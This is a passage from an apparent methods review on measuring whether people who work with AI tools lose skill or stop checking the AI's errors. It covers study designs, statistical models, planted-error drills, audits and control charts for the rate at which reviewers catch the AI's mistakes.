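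The three studies measure different things, so all of their results could be true. AI may affect beginners differently from experienced doctors. Experienced doctors may also search less carefully on days without AI because they expect it back tomorrow, then recover once it has gone for good. Pedersen and colleagues favour this second explanation for the difference between the Norwegian and Polish results, and suggest that the effect in Poland may wear off. That is plausible, but the fall in Poland may also have had little to do with AI. The Norwegian results average each doctor's whole last phase, often more than 100 colonoscopies, so they would barely show a short dip at the start. Plotting those colonoscopies in order would help to decide between the two explanations.

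Pedersen and colleagues describe a longer study by Okumura and others in which detection without AI held steady over three years, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this "a reassuring signal", but doctors could also have improved for other reasons over that time.

### Losing a skill and never gaining it

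We can learn little from beginners about whether experts decline, because people can't lose a skill they never learned. In the clearest experiment on beginners, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 software engineers, most of them junior, who knew Python but had never used a Python library called Trio. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. The researchers randomly gave half of them an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

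Engineers who had used the AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those who had not (p = 0.01). The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code, the skill a programmer needs to check an AI's work. Engineers without the AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which may be how they learned.

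Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the AI. Anthropic, which published the study, used screen recordings to sort 24 of the AI users into two groups. The twelve who relied on the AI to write or fix their code averaged about 33%. The other twelve, who asked for explanations or asked only conceptual questions, averaged about 69%, roughly the same as engineers without AI. But the engineers chose how to use the AI, so those who asked questions may have been more curious or capable to begin with.

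The quiz came minutes after a single session, so the experiment does not show whether the gap would last or whether the engineers would catch up after a few more weeks of using Trio. Fan reviews trials with longer delays before testing, and their results conflict. In one with 120 people, those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. In another, with 211 people, an assistant raised unaided scores, and most of the gain remained after a week.

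The design of the AI may explain part of the disagreement. In a trial with about 1,000 school students, which Fan also describes, a maths tutor based on GPT-4 raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores by 17% on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127% and did not detectably lower exam scores. An organisation that trains beginners should therefore test the exact tool and settings the beginners will use, since findings about AI in general may not apply.

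### Measures of skill change

Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose a *Human Cognitive Drift Rate*, the change in unaided performance per unit of time:

HCDR = (*Q*(*t*₂) − *Q*(*t*₁)) / (*t*₂ − *t*₁)

where *Q*(*t*) is a person's score at time *t* with the AI off. Someone who falls from 80% to 74% in six months has a rate of −1 point per month. Di Santi and Florida treat zero or above as sustainable and anything below as a sign that the person is handing over too much to the AI.

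So far they have tried the measure only in a computer simulation into which they had programmed the skill loss. With real people, chance would be a serious problem. Someone whose true accuracy stays at 80% and who takes two tests of 50 cases six months apart could easily get a rate anywhere from −2.6 to +2.6 points per month. About half of all people whose skill is stable would get a rate below zero. The measure also has no comparison group, so the trainees in the earlier example, who rose from 40% to 60% when they could have reached 70%, would count as a success.

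Fan's Δ*K* is stricter because it also measures whether people retain the skill after a delay and can apply it to new problems. Fan proposes linking people's records of AI use, with their consent, to separate tests taken without AI, and varying whether the AI gives answers, hints or feedback. Nobody has run this study yet.

Some fields already hold unassisted tests for other reasons. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for competitive programmers, from 2018 to 2025. Some also entered major contests that forbid AI. Among users with no link to those contests, practice that looked more reliant on AI was associated with slower improvement. Among recent entrants who had reached one of the contests, a shift towards such practice was associated with better results without AI. This fits the idea that some people use AI to learn and others to avoid learning.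 But only good programmers reach the contests, so the contest results are weak evidence about people whose skill AI may have held back. A company that tested only volunteers would have the same problem.

All these measures need repeated tests. In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) points out that researchers have mostly studied single sessions, even for methods meant to keep people thinking, such as asking for their judgment before showing the AI's answer. People may come to rely on these prompts too, and stop reflecting when the software no longer asks them to.

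### Which skills are worth keeping

Some skills may not be worth testing. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who once worried that young colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen and repair the damage if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, surgeons can treat many of those complications without opening the abdomen, so the missing skill matters much less.

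This is one surgeon's recollection, but the argument is sound if three conditions hold. First, there has to be another way to cope when the new method fails. It took years for keyhole surgery to develop one, and until then some patients still needed a surgeon with the old skill. Second, people have to notice the failure. A surgeon can usually see that an operation has gone wrong, but an examination in which the AI misses an adenoma looks like a normal one. Third, the old skill must not be the one people use to check the new tool.

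Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their programming quiz, partly because a programmer who forgets the exact form of a command can look it up or ask the AI. They kept the questions on finding errors, because a programmer who can't find errors has no good way to tell whether the AI's code is right.

Van de Sande and colleagues prefer the term "skill reallocation". A doctor who no longer has to watch every frame for small growths might pay more attention to exposing hidden parts of the bowel, or to deciding which growths matter. They think this is harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent, degraded or misleading. They recommend reporting performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular work with the AI off. If doctors have moved their attention elsewhere, something else should have improved, so their account can be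 tested. The unchanged number of advanced adenomas in Poland is compatible with it, but too imprecise to count as support.

Outages are easier to plan for than the AI's mistakes. During an outage, a hospital can often postpone routine colonoscopies, or send patients to a few doctors who have stayed practiced at working without the AI. It can't rely on those few doctors to catch the AI's mistakes, because nobody knows in advance which patients to send to them. If the hospital relies on people to catch such mistakes, every doctor who works with the AI needs to be able to work without it.

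An evaluator can check whether the skill still helps people catch the AI's errors by comparing how well people with high and low scores on the unassisted test do on cases the AI gets wrong. If the high scorers catch many more of the errors, the skill is worth protecting. If the two groups catch about the same number, even on rare and severe cases, the hospital could reasonably stop maintaining the skill, provided it has another plan for outages.

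## Designing the study and estimating a trend

A hospital that tests its radiologists in January and again in December will almost always find some difference. The evaluator can't attribute that difference to the AI without knowing what would have happened if the radiologists hadn't used it. The tests also need to include enough AI errors for the radiologists to catch or miss, because a difference based on only a few errors could be due to chance.

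### Four study designs

| Design | How it works | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated laboratory sessions | The same people return for several sessions, and the evaluator controls the AI's output | How people respond when the AI's quality changes | People use the AI for hours, not months, with little at stake |
| Randomised days or cases | Chance decides when each person has the AI | The AI's immediate benefit during real work | Habits from days with AI can carry over to days without it |
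| Staggered introduction (stepped wedge) | Sites get the AI one after another, in random order | The effect of months of use, separate from season and other shared changes | Few sites supply data on the longest use |
| Before-and-after series (interrupted time series) | The evaluator measures results every month before and after a single start date | Whether the level or the trend changed at that date | Something else may have changed at the same time |

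Berger and colleagues found that most experiments on people and AI last one session, so even a few repeated sessions are an improvement. *HINT* (Chen, Schnabel and colleagues, 2022) presents a Microsoft tool for running repeated sessions with online workers before a company releases a product. Each worker did six short tasks in an email program, the first two without AI and the last four with it. In some groups, the AI's quality changed halfway through the four AI sessions. When an AI that flagged emails about events got worse, people used it less, but when it got better, they hardly responded. One worker wrote that it "was wrong so often I just ignored it".

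Two groups used AIs of different quality and finished with similar scores, but the group with the better AI had scored significantly lower without it, so it gained more. Without the sessions that measured this, readers might have concluded that AI quality made no difference. However, the sessions without AI always came first, so practice could explain part of each group's gain. Adding a final session without AI, or a group that never gets the AI, would solve this.

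Randomising cases gives a more realistic measure of the AI's benefit, because people do their normal work. METR did this with 246 software tasks. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reanalysed the data to see what this design can establish. Developers did each task only once, either with or without AI, so the data show average times but not which tasks the AI sped up. AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

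The average effect depends on how the evaluator calculates it, and Lijo gets a slowdown of either 19% or 24% from the same tasks. Suppose AI lengthens ten one-hour tasks to 1.2 hours each and shortens one 20-hour task to 14 hours. The average change per task is a 15% increase, but total time falls by 13%, from 30 hours to 26. An evaluator who switched from one calculation to the other halfway through a study would see a trend even if AI's effect had stayed the same, so evaluators need to choose one before the study starts.

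Randomising days or cases is less suitable for measuring long-term effects, because months of AI use may also change how people work without it, as may have happened in the Polish colonoscopy study.

A stepped wedge provides a comparison with people who have never had the AI, at least for a while. Suppose four hospitals introduce an AI in random order:

| Hospital | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Quarter 5 |
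|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No AI | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| B | No AI | No AI | AI | AI | AI |
| C | No AI | No AI | No AI | AI | AI |
| D | No AI | No AI | No AI | No AI | AI |

In quarter 4, hospital A is in its third quarter with the AI and hospital D has never used it. A winter rise in difficult cases would affect both, so an evaluator comparing them would not mistake it for an effect of the AI. The design also suits organisations that have decided to give everyone the AI but can't install it everywhere at once. However, only hospital A reaches a fourth quarter of use, and by then no hospital without the AI remains to compare it with. The analysis should count time from each hospital's start date. If the evaluator assumes that the AI has the same effect throughout, the estimate can be badly wrong when the effect grows or fades.

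When everyone gets the AI on the same day, the evaluator can still use a before-and-after series:

score = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × month + *b*₂ × after + *b*₃ × months since the AI arrived

Here "after" is 0 before the hospital introduces the AI and 1 afterwards. The term *b*₂ is the immediate jump, and *b*₃ is the change in the monthly trend. At least a year of earlier results helps separate a seasonal dip from an effect of the AI. To rule out a one-off change, such as Poland's suspension of its screening programme, the evaluator also needs results from similar hospitals without the AI.

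### Practice, novelty, dropout and being observed

People who repeat a task usually get better at it, with or without AI. A comparison group that does the same number of cases without AI shows how much of the improvement comes from practice.

The first weeks with a new tool may also differ from later use. Long, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems* that initial excitement, or simply believing that a tool works, can distort early results. Some people may also test a new AI carefully at first because they don't yet trust it. The evaluator can decide in advance to report the first month separately. Dropping it would hide any harm the AI does while people are learning to use it.

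Dropout can produce a trend even if no reviewer gets better or worse. Suppose a third of reviewers catch 80% of the AI's errors, a third catch 60% and a third catch 40%, for an average of 60%. If the weakest third leave, the average rises to 70%. Even short studies lose people. Chen and colleagues recruited 50 workers for each of eight tests and analysed between 30 and 44 of them, after excluding those who did not finish or whose work failed a basic quality check. An evaluator should compare the early results of people who stay with those of people who leave, and ask anyone who leaves to take a final test.

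People may also work differently when they are being watched. In *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, participants missed fewer targets when a camera recorded them, although the result was only just significant (p = 0.047). If people check carefully at the start of a study and then forget they are being watched, their performance will fall back to normal, and the evaluator could mistake this for complacency. Software logs are less intrusive than a camera or an observer, and starting them months before the AI is introduced gives people time to get used to them.

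### A model of the trend

An average for each month ignores the fact that some people are better than others and some cases are harder. A *mixed-effects logistic model* takes both into account. If *p* is the probability that person *i* decides case *j* correctly, then

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁·AI + β₂·time + β₃·(AI × time) + *u*₀ᵢ + *u*₁ᵢ·time + *v*ⱼ

The left side is the log-odds of a correct decision, which keeps *p* between 0 and 1. "AI" is 1 if the person had the AI and 0 if not. The β terms describe a typical person on a typical case:

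- β₀ is the starting level without AI.
- β₁ is the AI's benefit at the start.
- β₂ is the trend without AI.
- β₃ is the change in the AI's benefit per unit of time.

The other terms are differences from that typical result. Each person has their own starting level (*u*₀ᵢ) and slope (*u*₁ᵢ), and each case has its own difficulty (*v*ⱼ). If the same people work both with and without the AI, the model should also let the AI's benefit, and how that benefit changes over time, vary from person to person.

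A negative β₃ means that the AI's benefit is shrinking, but the reason could be good or bad. In these invented examples, people start at 80% without AI and 90% with it, and time is in months:

| What happens | β₂ | β₃ | Right without AI, start to month 12 | Right with AI, start to month 12 | AI's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People check the AI less | 0 | −0.05 | 80% to 80% | 90% to 83% | 10 to 3 points |
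| People get better at the task alone | +0.05 | −0.05 | 80% to 88% | 90% to 90% | 10 to 2 points |
| People lose skill | −0.05 | +0.05 | 80% to 69% | 90% to 90% | 10 to 21 points |

The first two rows have the same β₃, although only the first is a problem. In the third, β₃ is positive only because people are losing skill. The evaluator should therefore publish both lines as well as β₃.

The log-odds scale can also mislead. If practice adds 0.1 to the log-odds each month both with and without AI, accuracy after a year is 93% without AI and 97% with it. The benefit of AI has fallen from 10 points to 4 even though β₃ is zero. Converting the results back to percentages avoids this confusion.

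To study the catch rate, the evaluator fits the model only to cases where the AI was wrong. Everyone in that analysis has the AI, so β₁ and β₃ drop out and β₂ shows whether people catch fewer errors over time.

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, used a simpler model of this kind at two NHS trusts. Four readers at each trust accepted or rejected an AI's findings on 18 chest X-rays in each of ten sessions over three months. At one trust, the acceptance rate did not change significantly. At the other, the log-odds of acceptance rose by 0.074 per session (interval 0.012 to 0.137), taking the rate from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth.

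The model gave each reader a separate starting level but the same slope. The individual charts suggest that the slopes differed, since one reader accepted more over time, one accepted less, and two showed no sustained change. When slopes differ, a single-slope model produces an interval that is too narrow, because it treats 720 decisions by four people as if they came from many more people. The abstract suggests "evolving automation bias", but the researchers concede in the text that they had no right answers to check against, so the readers may instead have learned that the AI was usually correct.

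The way the study assigned X-rays to sessions is worth copying. All the readers at a trust saw the same 180 X-rays, but not in the same sessions, so a batch of hard cases could not lower everyone's results at once.

All these models fit a straight line on the log-odds scale, which can miss a rise followed by a fall. Suppose reviewers catch 50% of the AI's errors at first, then 60% and 65% as they learn its weaknesses, then 60% and 50% as they check less carefully. The best straight line through these five results is flat at 57%. An evaluator who reported only the slope would wrongly conclude that nothing had changed, when reviewers had improved by 15 percentage points and then lost the whole gain.

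Estimating each period separately would reveal the curve. Adding a time-squared term would too, and it needs less data, but it assumes the curve is a parabola. It would fit poorly in the chess experiment that Liu reanalysed, where good moves fell sharply as soon as the AI got worse and then partly recovered. A model of that experiment needs a jump when the AI got worse and a separate slope afterwards.

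### How many errors the study needs

Suppose an AI is wrong on 5% of cases. A test with 400 cases contains only 20 errors. If reviewers catch 12 of them, the catch rate is 60%, and its 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 20) = 0.21

So the true rate could be from about 39% to 81%. Luis and colleagues' estimates for each reader in each session were similarly uncertain, since an acceptance rate of 70% on 18 X-rays also has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points.

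To detect a fall from *p*₁ to *p*₂ between two periods, with the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of success (the study's *power*), the number of errors needed in each period is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For a fall from 60% to 40%, this gives 7.85 × 0.48 / 0.04, or about 95 errors. At an error rate of 5%, collecting 95 errors requires 1,900 ordinary cases per period. Detecting a fall half as large, from 60% to 50%, would take about 385 errors and 7,700 cases.

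This calculation assumes that every error is independent evidence. In practice, a careful reviewer catches most errors and a careless one misses most, so 20 errors seen by one person reveal less than 20 seen by 20 people. If each reviewer sees *m* errors and the correlation between results from the same reviewer is ρ, the evaluator multiplies the number of errors by

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

With 20 errors per reviewer and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. The study now needs about 185 errors per period, or 3,700 cases, so it needs at least ten reviewers. Recruiting more reviewers helps more than giving each one extra cases, because at this correlation even thousands of errors seen by one reviewer provide no more information than 20 independent ones.

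The full multiplier applies if different reviewers take part in each period. Testing the same reviewers twice is more efficient, because a reviewer who is always careful affects both results equally. If every reviewer's catch rate fell by the same amount, the multiplier would drop to about 0.95. Since some reviewers change more than others, the real multiplier will lie between 0.95 and the full value, and an evaluator without pilot data should plan for the full value.

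### Planting errors

Few organisations can spare 3,700 cases per period, and experts would have to check all of them to find out where the AI was wrong. The evaluator can instead plant errors by taking cases with known answers, replacing the AI's correct output with a wrong one, and mixing these cases into people's work.

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) describes how to plant errors in an AI's outputs in a workplace. Someone can edit the outputs by hand or instruct a language model to mislead the user. When the researchers instructed GPT-4o Mini to do this, it gave a wrong answer, with a plausible explanation, to a medical question it usually got right. They define over-reliance as following the AI on a problem that the person would solve better alone. The planted errors should therefore fall on cases that people usually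 get right without help, because missing an error on a case that nobody can solve doesn't indicate poor checking.

Inserting unannounced errors into live work gives the most realistic results but carries the most risk. Hunter and colleagues suggest scheduling drills away from emergencies, letting some doctors suspend them, and checking afterwards that nobody came to harm. They rule out drills in live nuclear command. They also recommend telling people about their mistakes and, if the problem continues, training them. Feedback and training are sensible for safety but will change the trend being measured. If delaying feedback is safe, the evaluator can give it to a random half of the reviewers first and compare the two halves.

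Planted errors also have to resemble real ones. Airports similarly insert pictures of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, screeners recognise some of the pictures as artificial, and others show weapons where a terrorist wouldn't put them because they would be easy to find. The AI's own past errors are a better source than invented ones, but an organisation's records contain only the errors that someone noticed, which may be easier to spot than average.

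The mix of errors and what counts as catching one should stay the same in every period. In *EduPanel*, experts disagreed with 51% of the planted errors in which the AI reported something that wasn't there, and 40% of those in which it overlooked something. A later test with more overlooked items would therefore seem to show a decline. The experts revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong, compared with 17% where it was right, so counting disagreements as catches would give very different results from counting revised ratings.

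### How planted errors change behaviour

People search harder when they expect to find something, so planting errors can raise the catch rate that the evaluator wants to measure. Lijo's model of checking gives an idea of how large this effect could be. A worker looks for an error in an AI's draft, and each further minute is less likely to reveal one. A worker who stops when another minute would cost more than it is likely to save will have

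catch rate = 1 − *q*₀ / *q*

where *q* is the error rate the worker expects and *q*₀ is the rate below which checking isn't worth the time. If people catch 60% of errors when 5% of outputs are wrong, *q*₀ is 2%. The table shows what happens if the evaluator plants enough errors to reach 95 and reviewers adjust to the new rate.

| Ordinary cases per period | Real errors | Planted errors | Outputs that are wrong | Predicted catch rate |
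|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,900 | 95 | 0 | 5% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 45 | 9% | 78% |
| 400 | 20 | 75 | 20% | 90% |

In the last row, the hospital would measure a catch rate of 90% although its reviewers normally catch 60%. Real people are unlikely to follow the formula this closely. Lijo tested the model only on an AI reviewer. It checked more when the stated error rate rose, but it switched abruptly instead of gradually.

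Evidence from people supports the general pattern. They miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only 1% did.

The effect also seems to occur in experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary breast screening over nine months. The mammograms had invented names and record numbers, and radiologists were told that a case was part of the study only if they tried to file an abnormal report on it. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers, and none reported recognising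 an inserted case. When six of them later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%.

In the laboratory, unlike in the clinic, the radiologists also knew they were in a study and read the cases in a single sitting without their usual duties. Evans and colleagues think motivation can't explain the gap, because people should try harder when they believe the patients are real. This is plausible but doesn't rule out interruptions or tiredness in the clinic. Whatever the cause, a laboratory test with many cancers would have made these radiologists look much better than they were in practice.

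A field experiment by Epping and colleagues gives stronger evidence of cause, because the researchers randomised the share of cancerous cells among images with known answers. On a medical labelling app, 290 people sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and normal. A third of the images had known answers and came with feedback. Cancerous cells always made up 20% of the other images. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells among the known images from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images and raised more false alarms. This change raised the overall share of cancerous cells only from 20% to 30%. But the known images also determined who won prize money, so people may have responded to the feedback and prizes as well as to the number of cancerous cells.

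Planting one kind of error may not improve people's detection of another. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to look for a T or an O among similar letters. In one of their experiments, adding 50 trials with a planted target to 150 ordinary ones raised detection in the ordinary trials from 68.7% to 74.4%. The gain came mostly from the letter that the researchers planted more often. In another version, they planted only one of the letters, and detection of the other did not improve. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes that resembled the target they had seen most, which may explain these results. Likewise, radiologists who repeatedly see planted false marks may become better at rejecting marks without becoming better at finding aneurysms that the AI missed.

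People may also catch more errors because they reject more of everything. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) had people search simulated images for targets that appeared in 4% of them, then added enough images with a target to raise the share to 44%. This seemed to increase both detection and false alarms compared with the double reading used in Australian breast screening. They found no convincing evidence that people had become better at telling targets from harmless shapes. An evaluator who plants errors should therefore also record how often people reject correct outputs.

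Planted errors make an AI seem less reliable, and experiments that vary reliability directly give mixed results on whether people detect more failures when reliability is lower. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites a study in which they did, but Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference in their experiments.

The simplest way for evaluators to limit the distortion is to plant errors slowly. Evans and colleagues planted cases that raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to 1%, a change they thought was too small to affect behaviour. But at one planted error per 100 cases, planting 95 takes about 9,500 cases, so this approach works best for large organisations or groups of hospitals that pool their results.

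Keeping the rate of planted errors the same in every period also helps. The catch rate will be too high throughout, but a fall from one period to the next can still be real. This fails if the planted errors keep reviewers alert and so prevent the decline the study is looking for. To test for that, the evaluator can randomly assign reviewers to different rates, such as 1%, 2% and 4%. If those who see more planted errors also catch a larger share, the evaluator can estimate what the catch rate would be with no planted errors. This problem matters less for an organisation that plans to plant errors permanently, as airports do, because its reviewers will normally work under the same conditions as in the study.

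The evaluator can also occasionally run a separate session with many errors. Chen and Howe report that the effect of a burst of frequent targets wears off within a few dozen trials, so ordinary work should soon return to normal. This session measures how well people can check when they expect mistakes, while a few hidden errors in daily work measure how well they usually check. If detection rates fall in both over a year, people are probably losing the ability to recognise errors. If the rate falls only for the hidden errors, people can still recognise errors but have stopped looking for them.

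### Whether a long study can keep up with the AI

A developer may replace a model before a year-long study of it produces results. METR's first experiment found that early-2025 tools slowed experienced developers down, and its follow-up suggests that later tools speed them up. A company choosing a coding agent in 2026 would learn little from the first estimate. The objection therefore holds for studies that estimate one model's benefit as a single figure, at least in fields where models change quickly. It is weaker in other fields. For example, the US Veterans Health Administration's risk algorithm used the same formula for at least five years, and neither of the chest X-ray tools in the NHS study changed during its three months.

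Some findings may also apply to later models. Whether people check less after months without a visible failure depends partly on the people, and psychologists were studying this long before language models existed. But a newer model may make errors that are harder to notice, so an evaluator can't assume that a catch rate measured with one version applies to the next.

When the model changes, the same users stay and keep their habits. In Chen and colleagues' study, workers who had learned to ignore a poor event detector hardly responded when it improved. A test of the improved version on new users would have missed this. An organisation with experienced staff therefore also needs to study the history of earlier versions.

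The evaluator can therefore treat each update as an event within one continuing study. The people, the fixed cases and the unassisted tests stay the same, and the model gains two terms for each update *k*:

γₖ × (after update *k*) + δₖ × (months since update *k*)

γ is the immediate change in results after an update, and δ is the change in trend that follows. A negative γ with a positive δ would mean that the update disrupted people at first and that they then adapted. Long and colleagues list bugs and updates among the main practical difficulties of long studies, but this approach lets the study measure the effect of updates.

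Giving each update to a random half of the reviewers first makes the comparison much stronger, because both halves work through the same month. Suppose an update arrives every month, half the team gets it a month early, and the team sees 20 AI errors a month, 10 in each half. If reviewers catch about 60% of errors, the margin of error for the effect of any one update is about 43 percentage points, too wide to be useful. Over twelve updates, the margin for the average effect falls to about 12 points, or somewhat more once the evaluator allows for differences between reviewers. A team of this size could learn whether updates usually disrupt its checking, but it would need planted errors to judge a particular update before the next one arrives.

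## Monitoring after deployment and deciding when to act

After a study, someone has to decide from its estimates, such as a catch rate of 52%, whether the system stays in use. If no limits were set beforehand, people who want to keep the system can usually find a result that favours it. The evaluator should therefore agree the limits, and what happens if a result breaches one, before anyone sees the data.

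### Acceptance rules

In this invented example, a hospital compares 1,000 cases from the first three months of use with 1,000 from the last three. The AI was wrong on 100 of the early cases and reviewers caught 70 of those errors. It was wrong on 50 of the later cases and reviewers caught 26.

| Rule | Limit | First period | Last period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined accuracy in the last period | At least 95% | 97.0% | 97.6% | Pass |
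| Accuracy in the worst condition | At least 85% | 89% | 88% | Pass |
| Catch rate | At least 50% | 70% | 52% | Pass |
| Fall in the catch rate | At most 10 points | – | 18 points | Fail |

The system still fails even though its average improved. The first rule uses the last period because an average over the whole study can hide poor results at the end. If accuracy is 98%, 96%, 94% and 90% in four successive quarters, the average is 94.5%, but accuracy for current patients is only 90%.

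A system that lets through 24 errors per 1,000 cases instead of 30 can still fail because, as in the earlier worked example, a team that catches a smaller share of errors loses more accuracy if the AI gets worse. The hospital doesn't have to withdraw the system when this happens. It could decide in advance to investigate if the catch rate falls too far, and to take the AI off cases of the worst condition immediately if performance on them falls below the floor.

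The minimum catch rate should follow from how many missed errors the hospital can tolerate:

minimum catch rate = 1 − (tolerated missed errors / AI errors)

If the hospital tolerates 20 missed errors per 1,000 cases and the AI makes 50, reviewers have to catch at least 60% of the AI's errors. If the AI starts to make 80, reviewers have to catch at least 75%. The hospital should therefore recalculate this minimum whenever the AI's accuracy changes.

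The evaluator also has to decide whether the data must show that the system is still reliable or that it has become unreliable. With only 50 errors in the last period, the 95% interval for the catch rate runs from about 38% to 66%, so the system's "pass" on the third rule could be luck. A stricter rule would require the whole interval to lie above 50%, which would take at least 32 caught errors out of 50. The lenient version makes it easy to pass in a small study, because there is too little data to show a problem, while the strict version can fail a good system for the same reason. To show reliably that a catch rate of 60% has not fallen by 10 points, an evaluator needs about 375 errors in each period, even if the rate has not changed. The strict version makes sense where a missed error could kill someone, and the lenient one where errors are easy to fix.

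### Checking live work when the right answer arrives late

Once the system is in daily use, nobody knows straight away which of the AI's outputs were wrong. The most direct way to find out is an audit, in which experts judge a random sample of finished cases without seeing what the AI or the reviewer decided.

The sample has to include outputs that reviewers accepted, because that is where the missed errors are. Suppose reviewers handle 10,000 cases in a month, override the AI on 400 and accept its output on 9,600. Experts check all 400 overrides and find that 300 of them corrected a real error. They also check a random 480 of the accepted outputs, or 5%, and find 10 errors. That implies about 200 errors among all the accepted outputs, so

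catch rate = 300 / (300 + 200) = 60%

An audit of the overrides alone would have found no missed errors. But the estimate depends heavily on those 10 errors, and its 95% interval runs from about 45% to 76%. Checking four times as many accepted outputs would narrow it to roughly 52% to 68%. The hospital can save effort by sampling more heavily where it expects errors, such as cases where the AI had low confidence, as long as it then weights each group by its share of all accepted outputs.

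Later events sometimes reveal the right answer, as when a patient returns with a cancer that an earlier scan had shown. These outcomes are easy to collect, but they can create a false trend. If half of all missed cancers are found within a year and the rest take up to three, this year's scans will always seem to contain fewer misses than older ones. The evaluator can avoid this by grouping outcomes by the date of the scan and counting only cancers found within, say, 12 months of it. The newest scans that can be counted are then a year old, so the results come too late for a warning, but they can still be used to check whether the audits were right.

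The software can record agreement between the person and the AI immediately, for every case. Agreement is a weak substitute for the catch rate, though. If people never reject a correct output, the AI is right on a share *a* of cases and people catch a share *c* of its errors, then

agreement = 1 − (1 − *a*) × *c*

| | AI right | Errors people catch | Agreement | Final decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
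| At first | 90% | 60% | 94% | 96% |
| Later, with a better AI | 95% | 60% | 97% | 98% |
| Later, with less checking | 90% | 30% | 97% | 93% |

Agreement rises from 94% to 97% in both later cases, but final decisions improve in one and get worse in the other. A change in agreement therefore justifies auditing more cases, but not retraining anyone.

### A control chart for the catch rate

Audits and planted errors produce a stream of cases in which the AI was wrong and the evaluator knows whether the reviewer noticed. A *cumulative-sum chart* (CUSUM) turns that stream into an alarm. Suppose reviewers normally catch 60% of errors and the hospital wants to know if the rate falls to 40%. Each error gets a score, which is the logarithm of how much more likely the result would be at the bad rate than at the normal one:

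missed error: ln(0.60 / 0.40) = +0.405

caught error: ln(0.40 / 0.60) = −0.405

The evaluator adds up the scores as the errors come in, but never lets the total go below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + score)

The alarm sounds when the total reaches 2.0. Five misses in a row are enough, since 5 × 0.405 = 2.03. A mixture can also trigger it:

| Error | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
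| Result | Caught | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Total | 0 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 1.22 | 1.62 | 2.03 (alarm) |

Keeping the score from falling below zero prevents good past work from hiding a new problem. Without that limit, a team that had caught 20 more errors than it had missed would start from a score of −8.1 and could then miss 24 errors in a row without triggering an alarm.

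A higher alarm level gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real fall. For independent errors and a total that starts at zero, the averages are:

| Alarm level | Misses in a row needed | Errors until a false alarm (rate stays at 60%) | Errors until an alarm if the rate falls to 50% | Errors until an alarm if the rate falls to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 5 | 74 | 30 | 16 |
| 3.0 | 8 | 329 | 72 | 30 |
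| 4.0 | 10 | 800 | 110 | 40 |

If the hospital learns whether 10 errors a month were caught, an alarm level of 2.0 detects a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 40% in under two months on average, but gives a false alarm about every seven months. A level of 4.0 takes four months and gives a false alarm less than once every six years. If the AI makes 50 real errors a month, the fall lets through 10 more each month, so the higher level's extra delay lets through about 24 more errors for each real decline. But the higher level also avoids about three needless investigations every two years. If the errors are missed cancers, most hospitals would probably choose the lower level and accept the extra investigations.

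Comparing two fixed periods would require about 95 errors in each period to detect the same fall reliably. The chart is faster because it uses each result as it arrives and because the hospital tolerates an occasional false alarm.

Charting each reviewer separately is slow. If ten reviewers share those 10 known errors a month, each sees about one, and a chart for one person would take an average of 16 months to detect a fall to 40%. A single chart for the team is more practical. But the team chart can signal an alarm just because several errors in a row went to the least careful reviewer, so the evaluator should check who reviewed those errors.

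Some errors are also easier to catch than others, and missing an easy one is stronger evidence of poor checking. A *risk-adjusted* chart accounts for this. If reviewers normally catch 90% of a certain kind of error, a chart designed to detect a halving of the odds of catching it adds 0.60 to its running total for each miss and subtracts 0.10 for each catch.

### What FAMOS showed

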